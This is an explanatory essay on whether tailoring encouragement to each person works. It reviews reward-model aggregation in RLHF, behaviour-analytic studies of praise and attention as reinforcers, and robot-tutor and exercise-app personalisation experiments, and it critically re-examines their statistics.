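| Tier | Who sets the limits | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Governments | No user may personalise a model to produce child abuse material or incite genocide |
| Organisation's policy | The company or community that provides the model | One provider allows far-left or far-right models, while another permits only centrist ones |
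| Personal choice | The user | Reading level, style and what the model remembers |

The three-tier proposal is mainly about what people should be allowed to change, whereas the arguments about error concern what a system can learn. A company could accept all three tiers and still have too little data to learn a user's preferred style, in which case it could let the user choose a setting. The proposal also leaves the most disputed cases to providers, and Kirk and colleagues note that providers' reasons may include profit as well as ethics. Their co-author Bertie Vidgen said in a statement from the Oxford Internet Institute that personalised models feel like an obvious win, but "only up to a point".

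### Whose preferences a reward should represent

The calculations above measure a method's average error, which can hide large errors for unusual people. When T is 0.04, someone whose true response is 0.4 from the average is twice as far from it as is typical. For this person, the shared estimate has a squared error of 0.16 rather than 0.04, and their own data gives a more accurate estimate after 7 observations instead of 26. The weighted compromise doesn't account for how unusual they are, so at first it treats most of their difference from the average as noise. Kirk and colleagues also warn that minority communities may need the most personalisation, and so have to do the most work to get it.

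In their statistical review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) argue that researchers must decide what a reward model should estimate before they try to estimate it. They list several measures of utility, meaning how good an outcome is for someone: an average, one for each subgroup, one for each person, and a "robust aggregate", which could, for instance, protect whoever is worst off. These targets can favour different answers, as invented figures for two groups of users show.

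| Users | Share of all users | Utility of a short answer | Utility of a full answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 70% | 8 | 6 |
| Group B | 30% | 2 | 6 |
| Average | | 6.2 | 6.0 |

A reward model that represents the average favours the short answer. One that protects the worse-off group favours the full answer, because group B gets 6 from it and only 2 from the short answer. Giving each group its preferred answer raises the average to 7.4, but that requires knowing which group each user belongs to. More data would make the figures in the table more precise but would not settle which target is right.

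Developers usually have only people's choices between pairs of answers, not figures like these. In a model that Liu and colleagues describe, the probability that someone picks the better answer is

P = σ(β × (r₁ − r₂))

Here r₁ and r₂ are the utilities of the better and worse answers, β is how reliably the person judges, and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Developers can compare people's reliability if everyone shares the same utilities, but if each person has their own, they can infer only the product β(r₁ − r₂) from the choices. Someone who almost always picks the short answer may strongly prefer short answers, or may prefer them mildly and judge very consistently. An average across such people therefore depends on an assumption about how to compare the strength of their preferences.

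The average also depends on whom developers ask. Kirk and colleagues report that shared language models have typically relied on feedback from fewer than 100 people, following guidelines written by a few researchers, while hundreds of millions of people use the models. In the error calculation, the shared estimate was good because it came from a large sample of the people it would serve. If the raters differ systematically from the users, the shared estimate has an additional error that collecting more data from the same kinds of raters does not reduce.

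Asking more representative raters would reduce that error, but they would still disagree. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) reports that even trained annotators agreed only moderately about which personalised responses were good, and concludes that ideally the intended user should judge each response.

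## Whether praise and attention reinforce everyone's behaviour

Behaviour analysts can test directly whether praise reinforces a particular person's behaviour. In a reinforcer assessment, a researcher sets out tasks that earn different consequences and measures how much of each task the person does. In a preference assessment, the researcher offers the consequences themselves and records which one the person picks. This is quicker, but it measures only what the person likes.

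### Testing praise on six preschoolers

In *An evaluation of praise as a reinforcer for preschoolers' behavior*, Senn, Bayles and Bruzek (2020) assessed six children at a preschool that mixed typically developing children with children who had autism or a developmental delay. Each child sat in front of three copies of a task they could already do, such as dropping toy bears into a cup. The copies differed only in colour. At first, the adult said nothing. Then the adult gave praise, such as "Awesome", after every response on the yellow task and a neutral remark, such as "Keep going", after every response on the green task, but still said nothing after responses on the purple task.

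The green and purple tasks rule out other explanations. A child who just enjoys dropping bears into cups has no reason to favour yellow over purple, and one who wants any kind of attention should work as hard on green as on yellow.

Two of the six, Henry and Derek, did more of the task that earned praise. Clark and Penny did little of any task. Samuel worked for praise at first and then lost interest, so a shorter test would have misclassified him. Meredith started well on all three tasks and slowed down on all of them. The researchers then replaced the neutral remark with a favourite food, or with stickers in some of Penny's sessions. These last four children all did more of the task that earned the food or stickers, so they were able and willing to work for rewards other than praise.

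The result shows that praise does not reinforce everyone's behaviour, but it gives almost no idea of how common the exceptions are. Even if the six had been a random sample of children, the share of children who respond to praise could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 78%. Their teachers had also learned to praise often, so some of the children may have had all the praise they wanted before the test began. And Senn and colleagues did not offer food to Henry and Derek, who might have worked harder for food than for praise. Food may therefore be the stronger reward for every child, rather than for only some of them.

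### Praise and learning new words

Unlike dropping bears into a cup, the task in Senn and colleagues' second experiment required learning. They taught four of the children the names of animals in Spanish, or in sign language for Henry, who did not speak. An adult showed a picture and asked what it was. If the child didn't know, the adult prompted with the beginning of the word and then, if necessary, all of it. Each child learned several sets of words, each with a different consequence for a correct answer: nothing, a neutral remark, general praise ("Good job") or descriptive praise ("Good job saying pato"). For Clark and Meredith, the researchers later added a set in which correct answers earned food. They also let each child choose between the spoken consequences by touching coloured cards.

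| Child | Did praise reinforce the easy task? | Fastest learning | Slower learning | Preferred consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Henry | Yes | Prompts alone, or prompts with either kind of praise | Prompts with neutral remarks | Descriptive praise |
| Derek | Yes | Prompts alone | Prompts with praise or neutral remarks | Descriptive praise |
| Clark | No | Prompts with food | Prompts with general praise were slowest | Either kind of praise |
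| Meredith | No | Prompts with food | She mastered no other set | No response |

Praise did not speed up learning for any of the four, including the two whose behaviour it had reinforced. Henry learned as fast without it, and Derek learned faster without it. The children probably learned mostly from the prompts, because these gave them the answer, whereas praise only confirmed one they had already given. Derek's trials were also shorter when the adult said nothing, so he may have learned faster in order to finish sooner.

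Liking praise did not predict learning from it either. Derek chose descriptive praise but learned more slowly with it than with prompts alone. Clark liked general praise but learned most slowly with it. For three of these children, a tutor that used their favourite kind of praise would have pleased them without speeding up their learning.

No child did better with praise than with prompts alone. Prompts alone worked at least as well for Henry, Derek and Clark, and neither worked for Meredith. But the sets of words were not equally hard, and the researchers did not rotate them between conditions, so the children may have learned some sets slowly because the words were difficult. The children also earned the same consequence for a partly prompted answer as for an unaided one, which gave them less reason to remember the word.

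### Choosing between praise, conversation and silence

Praise is only one kind of attention. DeZayas, Pendergrass and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Social Consequences for Task Completion in Individuals with Autism Spectrum Disorder*, gave six autistic participants, aged 7 to 19, a choice of where to sit while they did puzzles or worksheets they had already mastered. Each completed item might earn praise on one side of the table, and on the other a remark about a favourite topic, such as Minecraft or scary stories, or no response from a researcher who was busy with a magazine. The participants could switch sides at any time.

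| Participant | Time with praise when the alternative was no interaction | Time with favourite topic when the alternative was no interaction | Time with favourite topic when the alternative was praise |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | 99% | 100% | 76% |
| Sam | 26% | 30% | 41% |
| Matt | 71% | 62% | 71% |
| Eric | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Milo | 81% | 73% | 67% |
| Eddy | 67% | 83% | 38% |

Five of the six spent more time with praise than with no interaction, and four preferred talk about a favourite topic to praise. Sam seems to be a real exception, because she spent about three quarters of her time on the silent side when the alternative was praise. DeZayas and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with more exceptions. Of 21 autistic children who could play near an adult or alone, nine spent more time near the adult, five spent more time alone, and seven divided their time about equally.

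The comparison between praise and conversation was uneven. In the sessions that the researchers could time, a remark about a favourite topic lasted about twice as long as a word of praise, so participants may have chosen the longer interaction rather than the more interesting one. The researchers also changed the procedure during the study. August at first chose his favourite researcher, whatever that person was offering. Milo favoured one side of the table, and when the researchers asked him to name his choice instead, he always named whichever option they had mentioned last. They fixed this by putting pictures on the table, but the changes meant that the six participants did not all take the same test.

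A choice between two options also cannot show how much someone values either. Eric spent all his time on the praise side when the alternative was silence, yet he asked the researchers, "Why do you keep saying those things?" People also don't always work harder with the consequence they spend more time with. When Milo could choose between silence and conversation about his favourite topics, he spent most of his time on the conversation side but completed tasks at a higher rate on the silent one.

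Asking people what they preferred was less reliable than watching them. All six said they preferred talk about their favourite things over praise, but Sam and Eddy had spent more time with praise.

### What preschoolers like and what they work for

*Preference and Reinforcer Effects of Different Forms of Attention in Young Children* (Harper, 2014), the largest of these studies, tested 31 typically developing children aged 2 to 5 at a university's child development centre. Each child could touch pictures that produced praise, conversation, or physical attention such as a tickle, a high-five or a hug. Thirteen chose conversation most, thirteen chose physical attention, three liked those two about equally, and two liked all three. None preferred praise to both of the others.

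On its own, the class's almost even split between two favourites looks like strong evidence for tailoring. Harper then tested what 17 of the children would work for. They could match letters of the alphabet, which they already knew how to do, or play with something else. Within each session, every correct match earned the same kind of attention.

For 14 of the 17 children, the type of attention they chose in the first test at least partly matched the type they worked for. The match was exact for seven, six of whom favoured conversation. The three children whose choices did not match had chosen physical attention in the first test but worked hardest for conversation.

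Going by Harper's descriptions of each child, conversation produced the most work, or about as much as any other kind of attention, for 16 of the 17 children. The exception was Colton, who worked more for physical attention and praise. A teacher who used conversation with everyone would therefore have chosen badly only for him. A teacher who gave each child whatever they had picked in the first test would have chosen well for Colton, but would have given tickles and hugs to three children who worked harder for conversation.

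Conversation had an advantage here too. Harper delivered each kind of attention the way the classroom's teachers did, so a burst of conversation lasted about five seconds, while praise or a hug lasted only one or two. If longer attention is more rewarding, a few extra seconds of praise or tickling might have changed the result.

Harper also increased the number of matches that ten of the children had to do for attention. They earned the first two rewards with one match each, the next two with two matches each, and so on until they stopped. On average, Sara would do up to 7 matches for one burst of conversation, but only 2.6 for physical attention and 0.33 for praise. Jake's figures were similar, while Bay worked about equally hard for all three. Harper, Dozier and colleagues (2021) concluded in the published version, *Preference for and reinforcing efficacy of different types of attention*,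 that attention kept the children working only when they received it fairly often.

These children already knew their letters, whereas *An Evaluation of the Reinforcing Effectiveness of Attention Topographies on Skill Acquisition* compared the same three kinds of attention while typically developing preschoolers learned new skills. Every child mastered some skills faster than others. These differences could come from the kind of attention or from the skills themselves, unless researchers repeat the comparison with each kind of attention paired with a different skill.

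### Whether a preferred interaction speeds up learning

The best evidence that fitting attention to a learner helps them learn comes from two autistic teenagers, Marley and Alex. Newman, Roscoe and Schaefer (2026), in *Generality of a Paired-Stimulus Preference Assessment*, first showed each teenager photographs of different interactions, two at a time, then gave them the interaction they picked. Marley picked head rubs on 92% of the trials that offered them and eye contact on 22%. Alex's favourite was "copy me", in which the researcher repeated what Alex had just said in the same tone. He picked it on 93% of trials and comments about his schedule on 32%.

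The researchers then taught them eight-step tasks, such as building a Lego structure, stuffing envelopes or editing a photograph. The tasks came in sets of three: one earned the learner's favourite interaction, one earned his least preferred, and one earned nothing. The researchers prompted the learner in all three. Both teenagers worked through four sets each, and in all eight sets the task that earned the favourite interaction was the first to be mastered.

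| Learner | Average trials to mastery with the favourite interaction | With the least preferred interaction | With prompts alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marley | 25 | 33 | 31 |
| Alex | 38 | 57 | 62 |

These figures may understate the benefit of the favourite interaction. Once a learner mastered one task in a set, the researchers used the favourite interaction for the other two as well, so the last two columns include some trials with it. Learners needed fewer trials with the least preferred interaction than with prompts alone in only two of the eight sets, and more in five.

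The pattern appeared eight times, so luck probably doesn't explain it. But the everyday tasks were of different kinds, and some may have been easier than others. Newman and colleagues had also recruited learners whose caregivers said they liked several forms of social interaction. The study compared each learner's favourite with his least favourite, rather than with the best shared option. Praise was among the photographs both teenagers chose from, and it came neither first nor last for either of them. Nobody taught Marley with "copy me" or Alex with head rubs, so the experiment doesn't show that the two needed different rewards.

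Newman and colleagues also found that preference tests can mislead. In a simpler task, learners moved a hand between two cards. Marley responded 13 times a minute for head rubs and never for eye contact when he could earn either. When head rubs were no longer available, he responded about 6 times a minute for eye contact and almost never for no reward. Alex showed the same pattern with comments about his schedule. A reward that someone never chooses over another can still work when it is the only one available, so a shared reward can be useful even if it isn't everyone's favourite.

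### Teaching people to respond to praise

If praise gains its value by coming before other good things, teachers can make it work for learners who ignore it by pairing it with something those learners already value. Teachers can then use praise for everyone instead of finding a different reward for each of these learners.

In *A comparison of two pairing procedures to establish praise as a reinforcer*, Dozier, Iwata and colleagues (2012) worked with 12 people with intellectual disabilities, aged 17 to 56, who had not responded to praise in a short test. The researchers used phrases the participants had probably not heard before, such as "keep on rockin' in the free world".

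For four participants, the researchers said a praise phrase and then gave a favourite food every 15 seconds, whatever the person was doing. After every 200 pairings, they checked whether praise alone would get the person to do something simple, such as touch their knee. For three of the four it did not, even after 1,600 to 2,400 pairings. The fourth, Ben, responded more at first but did not keep it up.

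The other eight received food and praise together, but only after doing something to earn them. When the researchers stopped giving food, four of the eight kept responding for praise alone and mostly stopped when they received nothing. In each of these four, praise also increased two other behaviours that had never been followed by food. The other four almost stopped responding without food.

Praise may therefore have to follow something the learner has done, as well as come before something pleasant. Dozier and colleagues caution that they did not compare the methods directly, since different people took part in each. Their results are still evidence against the common textbook account that simple pairing reliably turns a neutral event into a reinforcer.

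Later work is also mixed. In *The Effects of Contingent Pairing on Establishing Praise as a Reinforcer*, children with autism pressed a button more often for praise after researchers had paired the praise with a stronger reward, and six pairing sessions in a row worked better than three. Collins (2012), in *Establishing conditioned reinforcers via a schedule thinning procedure*, gradually made the pairing less frequent, and had moderate success with two participants and none with a third.

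Teachers can also use pairing with a whole class. Colombo, Mahmoudi and colleagues (2026), in *Appetitive Pavlovian conditioning in two inclusive kindergarten classrooms*, added two pairings a day to ordinary lessons. Typically developing children came to pay more attention to the paired signal than to an unpaired one, and to react to it more happily. Children with developmental disabilities also paid it more attention. The researchers did not report whether the signal could then reinforce behaviour, which a teacher would need to know.

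Pairing a shared signal with food weakens the case for tailoring, because some people who ignore the signal can learn to value it. But pairing failed for half the people in Dozier and colleagues' more successful experiment, and a teacher still has to find out who needs it and which food each of them likes. For a tutor that sees a learner for 20 minutes, using a signal the learner already values is more practical than pairing.

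### What group averages add

Experiments on groups are much larger, and they generally find that feedback helps. *The Effects of Feedback Interventions on Performance* (Kluger and DeNisi, 1996) combined 607 measured effects and found that feedback improved performance by an average of 0.41 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores are spread), although more than a third of the effects were negative. The experiments differed in their tasks and feedback as well as their participants, so the mixed results do not show that the same feedback helps one person and harms another.

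*The Power of Feedback Revisited* (Wisniewski, Zierer and Hattie, 2020) combined 435 studies of students and found a similar average effect, 0.48. Feedback had larger effects when it carried more information. This is consistent with the results for Henry, Derek and Clark, who learned new words at least as well from prompts alone as from prompts with praise from an adult. It also supports the earlier argument for giving everyone the hint that fits the mistake.

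Praise can improve learning without adding information, at least for movements. Sugawara and colleagues (2012), in *Social Rewards Enhance Offline Improvements in Motor Skill*, taught 48 adults to tap out a sequence with their fingers. Afterwards, some heard praise for their own performance, some saw another person receive praise, and the rest saw only a graph of how they had done. In a surprise test the next day, those praised for their own performance had improved the most. Shiomi and colleagues (2020), in *Two Is Better than One*, found a similar benefit when the praise came from robots or on-screen characters, which was larger when two of them gave it.

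Everyone in a praised group received much the same kind of praise, so a standard signal can work without being tailored to each person. Harper describes another example, a 1978 experiment in which 120 third-graders gave more correct answers when the adult's manner was warm than when it was cold.

These averages don't show how many people benefited. Suppose praise raises a group's average score by 5 points. Everyone may have gained 5, or half may have gained 15 while the other half lost 5. Praising everybody is better than praising nobody in both cases, but in the second a tutor would do better still by praising only the half who gain. Each adult in Sugawara and colleagues' experiment was either praised or not, so the experiment can't show how the same person would have done in the other group.

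The single-case studies follow individuals closely, but they have few participants, many of whom are autistic or have an intellectual disability. Dozier and colleagues chose people whom praise had failed to motivate. Autism can also affect how people respond to social attention. These results therefore cannot be used to estimate how much adults using a tutoring program differ in their response to praise.

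Social rewards chosen for each person are also rare in research. Morris and Bridges (2024), in *On the Identification and Use of Social versus Nonsocial Reinforcers*, examined 1,669 behaviour-analytic studies published between 2015 and 2023. Only 2% used a social reward chosen through a preference assessment, while 50% used a generic one, such as the same praise for everybody, and 48% used no social reward. Morris and Bridges also cite two reviews which found that people learned skills better with food, toys or tokens than with social rewards. The social rewards in those studies were almost always generic, so the reviews don't show whether better-chosen ones would have worked as well.

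### Separating lasting differences from noise

To settle the matter, researchers would have to test the same people repeatedly. Each learner would receive encouragement in some short blocks of practice and error notices in others, in random order over several weeks. Every block would need new material of similar difficulty, because learners may already know words from earlier blocks. The researchers would then pair each encouragement block with an error-notice block, calculate the difference in learning within each pair, and randomly split each person's pairs into two halves.

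If people really differ in which signal suits them, those who did better with encouragement in one half should also tend to do so in the other. The expected correlation between the halves is

r = T/(T + S/n)

As before, T is the variation between people and S is the noise, but here both refer to the difference between the two signals. Each half contains n comparisons. If T is zero, the correlation should be close to zero, however much people seem to differ in either half alone. If S is 1 and T is 0.25, the expected correlation is 0.5 with four comparisons per half and 0.8 with sixteen.

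A high correlation would show that the differences last, but not that there is a crossover. The researcher would therefore use one half to pick the best signal for each person and for the whole group, and the other half to see which choice led to more learning.

Parts of this design already exist. Newman and colleagues withdrew and restored the rewards in the card task, and both teenagers returned to the same favourite. There is still no equally careful study of dozens of ordinary learners that measures learning and uses a good shared signal as the comparison. With sixteen comparisons in each half, each person would need to complete 64 blocks, or more than five hours of practice if each block lasts five minutes.

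## Whether robots that learn each person's preferred encouragement teach better

Few teachers have five hours to find out which kind of encouragement helps each learner. A machine could find out while it teaches, by trying different messages, recording what the learner does after each one, and repeating those that seem to work. Between about 2015 and 2019, several teams built robots that did this. The larger experiments since then have used phone messages about exercise.

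The robots used in these experiments are now old technology. Baxter had no built-in voice, so its words came from a speaker off to one side. But any tutor that learns about one person from a short lesson still faces the problems found in these experiments.

### How Baxter chose what to say

Roy and colleagues recruited 34 people, aged about 20 on average. The robot Baxter taught each of them a set of markers, showed them a pattern made from the markers, then shuffled the blocks and asked them to rebuild it. After a mistake, 11 people got no encouragement, 11 got a randomly chosen type, and 12 got the type that the robot's program selected for them. The program had four options: kind words, a hint, a plain statement that the marker was right or wrong, and a pat on the back with kind words.

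Each option had a weight, which was the probability of choosing it. All four weights started at 0.25. If the learner corrected the mistake after a hint, the program added a step of 0.015 to the hint's weight and took the same total from the other three:

- hint: 0.25 + 0.015 = 0.265
- each other option: 0.25 − 0.015/3 = 0.245

If the learner got it wrong again, the hint lost 0.015 and each of the others gained 0.005. These figures follow the text, where Roy and colleagues say the step is shared equally among the remaining options. Their printed algorithm inverts the fraction and subtracts (n − 1)/step, which is 3/0.015 = 200, from weights that can't exceed 1, so it is presumably a misprint.

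The program then smoothed and rescaled the weights, but the step was too small for it to tailor much. Even if the program had picked the same option after each of the average learner's 6.6 mistakes and that option had always worked, its weight would have reached only about 0.35 before smoothing. Baxter would still have used something else about two thirds of the time. For a typical learner, the learned encouragement was therefore close to random. Roy and colleagues acknowledge that the sessions gave Baxter too few interactions to make much use of what it had learned.

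The program could also credit the wrong message. Suppose a learner has four markers left to try in one position and is guessing. The chance of success rises with each try, from 1 in 4 on the first to certainty on the fourth. The program credits whatever Baxter said just before the successful try and reduces the weight of the earlier messages. Roy and colleagues report that some participants did try block after block without attending to the robot.

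### Whether consolation is reinforcement

Roy and colleagues call all four options positive reinforcers, but the messages followed mistakes, so reinforcement would have meant more mistakes. The program checked for a correct next move, so it measured how well each message worked as a prompt.

Encouragement might instead reinforce persistence, since a learner who hears kind words after a failed attempt may be more willing to try again. The experiment could not detect this because Baxter did not move on until the learner had corrected the mistake, so everyone had to persist. Roy and colleagues tested tailored feedback on errors, which provides little evidence about whether people differ in what reinforces their behaviour.

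### What the mistakes show

After the teaching, participants rebuilt the pattern twice without encouragement and then identified two of the markers. The table gives the average number of mistakes in each phase, with the standard deviation in brackets.

| Phase | No encouragement | Random | Learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning the markers | 0.4 (0.84) | 0.8 (1.17) | 2.08 (3.92) |
| Learning the pattern | 2.08 (3.92) | 7.45 (8.37) | 4.5 (4.80) |
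| Rebuilding the pattern alone | 1.8 (3.65) | 1.33 (3.04) | 0.64 (1.80) |
| Identifying two markers | 1.2 (0.63) | 1.18 (0.87) | 0.83 (0.94) |

The learned group made the fewest mistakes when rebuilding the pattern alone, and Roy and colleagues report a significant difference from the random group (p < 0.05). A p-value is the probability of seeing a gap at least this large if the two treatments were equally good. But the published averages don't give that result. A t-test divides the gap between two averages by the amount that chance would typically produce:

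t = (1.33 − 0.64) / √(3.04²/11 + 1.80²/12) ≈ 0.65

This corresponds to a p-value of about 0.5. In the other three phases p is about 0.3 or higher, and in the first of them the learned group made more mistakes than the random group. Adding the last two phases together still gives a p-value of about 0.16, even under the most favourable assumption about how people's scores in the two phases were related. Roy and colleagues may have tested a different score, but they give no t value that would identify it.

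The table gives the same average number of mistakes, 2.08, and the same standard deviation for the learned group in the first phase and the no-encouragement group in the second. Because mistakes come in whole numbers, 12 people could average 2.08 by making 25 mistakes in total, but 10 or 11 people could not. Only the learned group had 12 members, so the no-encouragement group's entry is probably a copying error. Readers therefore can't tell from the table how many mistakes people made while learning the pattern without encouragement.

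The same reasoning shows how the mistakes were distributed when participants rebuilt the pattern alone. The learned group's average and standard deviation fit only one set of results for 11 people: nine made no mistakes, one made one, and one made six. The random group's figures fit nine people: seven made no mistakes, one made three, and one made nine. Roy and colleagues left out three participants who made no mistakes at any stage, which may be why the groups are smaller than at the start. If this is right, two people made all the mistakes in each group, and the apparent advantage of learned encouragement depends on those four people.

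The comparison with the first group is also unclear. Roy and colleagues say in one place that this group received no reinforcement and in another that it received simple yes-or-no feedback, which sounds much like plain correction, one of Baxter's four options.

### Whether Baxter found people's preferences

At the end, Roy and colleagues asked the 12 people in the learned group which kind of encouragement they preferred. Baxter's program had identified it for six of them, compared with the three expected from guessing. Guessing would get six or more right about one time in 20, so there is some evidence that the program had learned something about their preferences. But people may also name the message they heard most often, and the program's choices affected which message that was.

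People rated Baxter less useful as a teacher when it had learned their preferred encouragement. The learned group gave it 2.6 out of 5, compared with 3.63 from the random group and 4.0 from the group that got no encouragement. Relative to how much individuals varied, the learned and random groups differed about four times as much in these ratings as in the mistakes they made when rebuilding the pattern. Roy and colleagues suggest that people who did badly disliked the robot, but that doesn't explain why the group that later made the fewest mistakes rated it lowest.

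They also offer two measures of the program as evidence that it worked. One is entropy, which is highest when all the weights are equal and falls as they move apart. It fell during the lessons, but it would also have fallen if the weights had moved apart by chance. The other is regret, the difference between the highest weight and the weight of the option that Baxter used. Total regret was strongly correlated with the number of mistakes (r = 0.85). But each mistake could only raise the total or leave it unchanged, so people who made more mistakes would tend to have higher totals whether or not the program had learned anything.

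The Tetris experiment gave the program more opportunity to learn, with 15 minutes of play and a larger step of 0.05, and used seven kinds of hint. Players then played without help for up to five minutes. Learned hints did no better than random ones. The program identified people's preferred hint less than half the time and often confused one hint with another. Players rated the helpfulness of both learned and random hints at 2.5 out of 5, and of no hints at 2.1.

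Other researchers still see such results as support for tailoring. *Towards an Adaptive Robot for Sports and Rehabilitation Coaching* (2019) describes an experiment with the same three conditions and concludes that the robot taught more effectively when it learned which encouragement to use. Besides the statistical problems, this design has no group that receives the best single message.

### Tega and children's expressions

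*Affective Personalization of a Social Robot Tutor for Children's Second Language Skills* (Gordon, Spaulding and colleagues, 2016) describes a two-month study of Tega, a furry robot the size of a teddy bear that learned from children's facial expressions. In three preschool classrooms, Tega played a Spanish vocabulary game with children aged 3 to 5, while a cartoon toucan on a tablet taught the words. After each task, Tega chose one of seven responses: acting excited, acting thoughtful, acting frustrated, laughing, making an idle remark, yawning, or doing nothing.

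Software estimated two things from each child's face: valence, or how positive the expression was, from −100 to 100, and engagement, from 0 to 100. Tega's reward combined them:

r = 0.4 × (valence + 100)/2 + 0.6 × engagement

A child with a neutral expression and full engagement gives a reward of 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 100 = 80. A child with the most positive expression but half engagement gives 0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 50 = 70. Tega considered whether the child had answered correctly when it chose a response, but its reward did not measure whether the child learned words.

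The researchers then compared children's faces in the ten seconds before and after each of Tega's gestures. Only yawning significantly changed engagement, and the change was a decrease. So more than half of Tega's reward depended on engagement, which its gestures hardly affected. This would have made it harder for Tega to learn which responses worked.

Of the 34 children, 27 completed at least three sessions. Gordon and colleagues then excluded nine who were still learning English and did not follow the spoken instructions. That left nine children whose robot adapted to them and nine whose robot kept its starting rules. Between the first and last sessions, average valence rose by 7 points among children with the adaptive robot and fell by 18 among the others (p = 0.025).

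Most of that difference comes from the decline in the second group. The rise of 7 had a standard error of 6, so it could easily have been chance. The groups did not differ significantly in valence in either the first session or the last, so the adaptive group may have started a little lower and had less room to decline.

The robot with fixed rules was also a poor example of a shared signal. It mirrored the child's mood, with a bias towards negative responses when the child was wrong or distracted, and nobody tuned those rules before the trial. Gordon and colleagues found that children's valence dropped sharply after Tega's sad gesture and rose after a nod or an interested lean. A designer could use those averages to write more cheerful rules for everyone. The experiment doesn't show whether the adaptive robot did better because it suited each child, became more cheerful, or varied its behaviour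 more.

Gordon and colleagues also did not report which group learned more Spanish, though their 2016 paper shows that children learned some of the words, especially the most repeated ones. In the plan for the study, *Learning A Second Language with a Socially Assistive Robot*, Kory Westlund, Gordon and colleagues (2015) had predicted that children would learn more with personalised responses. They intended to test the children's vocabulary before the first session and after the last.

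Some of the learners these robots are meant to help have facial expressions that are especially hard to read. *Personalized Behaviour Models* (2022), a survey of robots for autism therapy, notes that autistic children often have difficulty expressing emotions, so a robot that learns from its estimates of their feelings may learn the wrong behaviour. About half of the children who signed up for the Tega study had special needs, though not necessarily autism.

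### Why different robots don't prove different children

By the last session, Tega had a very different set of rules for each of the nine children. Gordon and colleagues conclude that it had personalised its behaviour to each child. That is true in the sense that the rules differed, but they would also have differed if the children had been identical.

Tega distinguished 24 situations, such as when a child was smiling, engaged, playing and had answered correctly. With seven possible responses in each, it had 168 values to learn from seven sessions of a few minutes. It also chose its responses at random 75% of the time in the first session, 50% in the second and 25% after that. If it had taught identical twins who reacted to everything in the same way, it might have happened to laugh after one twin's correct answer, just before that child smiled at something else, and to yawn after the other's.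 In the first session, the program moved each value by up to half the difference between its estimate and the latest result, so the rules it learned for the twins would have diverged quickly.

Gordon and colleagues found that the rules were still changing after seven sessions. The early accidents would matter less if the rules had stopped changing. Akalin and Loutfi point out that progress is also slow because people's social signals change gradually, so a robot may have to wait to see the effect of what it did.

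A better test would split each child's sessions in half and train a separate set of rules on each half. If children really differ, the two sets for one child should resemble each other more than they resemble another child's. Researchers could also run the program on simulated children who are all alike to see how much the rules differ by chance alone.

### When the personalised robot did worse

A robot that learns a person's preference may repeat itself too much. In *When robot personalisation does not help* (Gao, Barendregt and colleagues, 2018), a robot called Pepper helped 24 adults learn to solve nonograms, logic puzzles in which numbers show which squares of a grid to fill in. Pepper could offer information, practical help, reassurance about the puzzle's difficulty, or emotional support such as "I am here for you". For half the participants, it gradually gave more of whichever kind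 led to faster progress and a "thank you". For the other half, it chose at random.

Everyone solved three puzzles alone, three with Pepper, and three more alone. Their solving times fell by similar amounts in both groups. But Gao and colleagues report that people whose robot varied its support randomly solved puzzles more efficiently with it, and liked it better, than people whose robot settled on a single kind of support.

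People may have got used to hearing the same kind of support, or Pepper may have settled on the wrong kind. Its learning period was set to 200 rounds by default, far more than three puzzles are likely to provide, and people who stayed silent might have been concentrating rather than displeased. The result shows that a program's estimate of a person's preference can become more certain without the program helping them more. With 12 people in each group, it doesn't show that personalised encouragement usually makes things worse.

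### Robots that tailored the lesson

Results look better when the robot adapts what it teaches. In *A Model-free Affective Reinforcement Learning Approach to Personalization*, Park, Grover and colleagues (2019) used Tega again, in a storytelling study of 67 children aged 4 to 6 who were bilingual or learning English. One group heard stories chosen for each child from a library of 81 books, one heard a fixed sequence, and one had no robot. The first two groups met the robot once a week for six to eight sessions.

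Half of the reward for this version of Tega came from the child's engagement and half from signs of learning, such as using a new word or a more advanced sentence when retelling the story. The children with personalised stories learned and retained more of the target words than either of the other groups, and used more of the target grammar. The fixed sequence was a fairer comparison than the untuned rules in the first Tega study because it included a range of difficulty and its versions of the four test stories became harder over time.

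But Park and colleagues deliberately kept Tega's expressiveness and conversation the same for both groups that met it, so their experiment supports matching story difficulty to the child but gives no evidence about matching encouragement. A robot can measure a child's vocabulary directly by listening, but it is harder to observe what encourages the child.

*Long-Term Personalization of an In-Home Socially Assistive Robot for Children With Autism* (2019) describes a robot that spent a month in the homes of autistic children and adjusted the difficulty of its maths games. Children completed an average of 14.1 sessions, and the robot needed a minimum number of games and regular use before it could adapt. Its average reward for each child matched the child's earlier scores on a standard maths test. This is good evidence that the robot had found the right level, but it also suggests that a short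 test could have set the starting level.

Baxter, Ashurst and colleagues (2017), in *Robot education peers in a situated primary school study*, placed robots in two matched primary classrooms for two weeks and personalised the robot's social behaviour in one of them. Children in both classrooms learned, but those with the personalised robot learned more of a subject that was new to them. This is the most encouraging robot result for tailored social behaviour. However, with only two classrooms, a difference between teachers or groups of friends could be mistaken for an effect of the robot. The personalised robot also adapted in several ways at once, so the result can't be credited to encouragement alone.

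Reviews can blur these differences. *On the impact of robot personalization on human-robot interaction* (2024) groups together personalised lessons, robots that ask learners for more information, and robots that choose a user's exercises. It reports benefits for learning, trust and perceived warmth, but the learning gains it describes came from personalised lessons, so they aren't evidence for personalised praise.

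Robots can also help learners after mistakes without discovering their preferences. The Berlin research cluster Science of Intelligence describes a 2026 experiment in which 90 adults received automated feedback during a robot-supported task, sometimes with a task hint or a question about their strategy. Neuroscience News reports that the feedback helped learners recover from mistakes.

### Personalised messages about exercise

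Phone apps can send messages to thousands of people for months, so they can provide much stronger evidence than a robot in a laboratory. App studies usually measure steps walked rather than learning, and the messages arrive before the behaviour, so they are more prompts than reinforcers. But app designers face the same choice between tailoring messages to each person and sending everyone the same ones.

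Aguilera, Arévalo Avalos and colleagues (2024), in *Effectiveness of a Digital Health Intervention Leveraging Reinforcement Learning*, ran a trial for 24 weeks and analysed 168 people with diabetes and symptoms of depression. One group received daily messages that a program selected using data about each person, such as age, depression score and recent steps. Another received random messages from the same collection, and a control group received only a weekly question about mood. The researchers estimated how each group's daily steps changed:

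| Group | Steps at the start | Steps at the end | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected by the program | 3,197 | 3,803 | 19% |
| Random | 3,698 | 3,757 | 1.6% |
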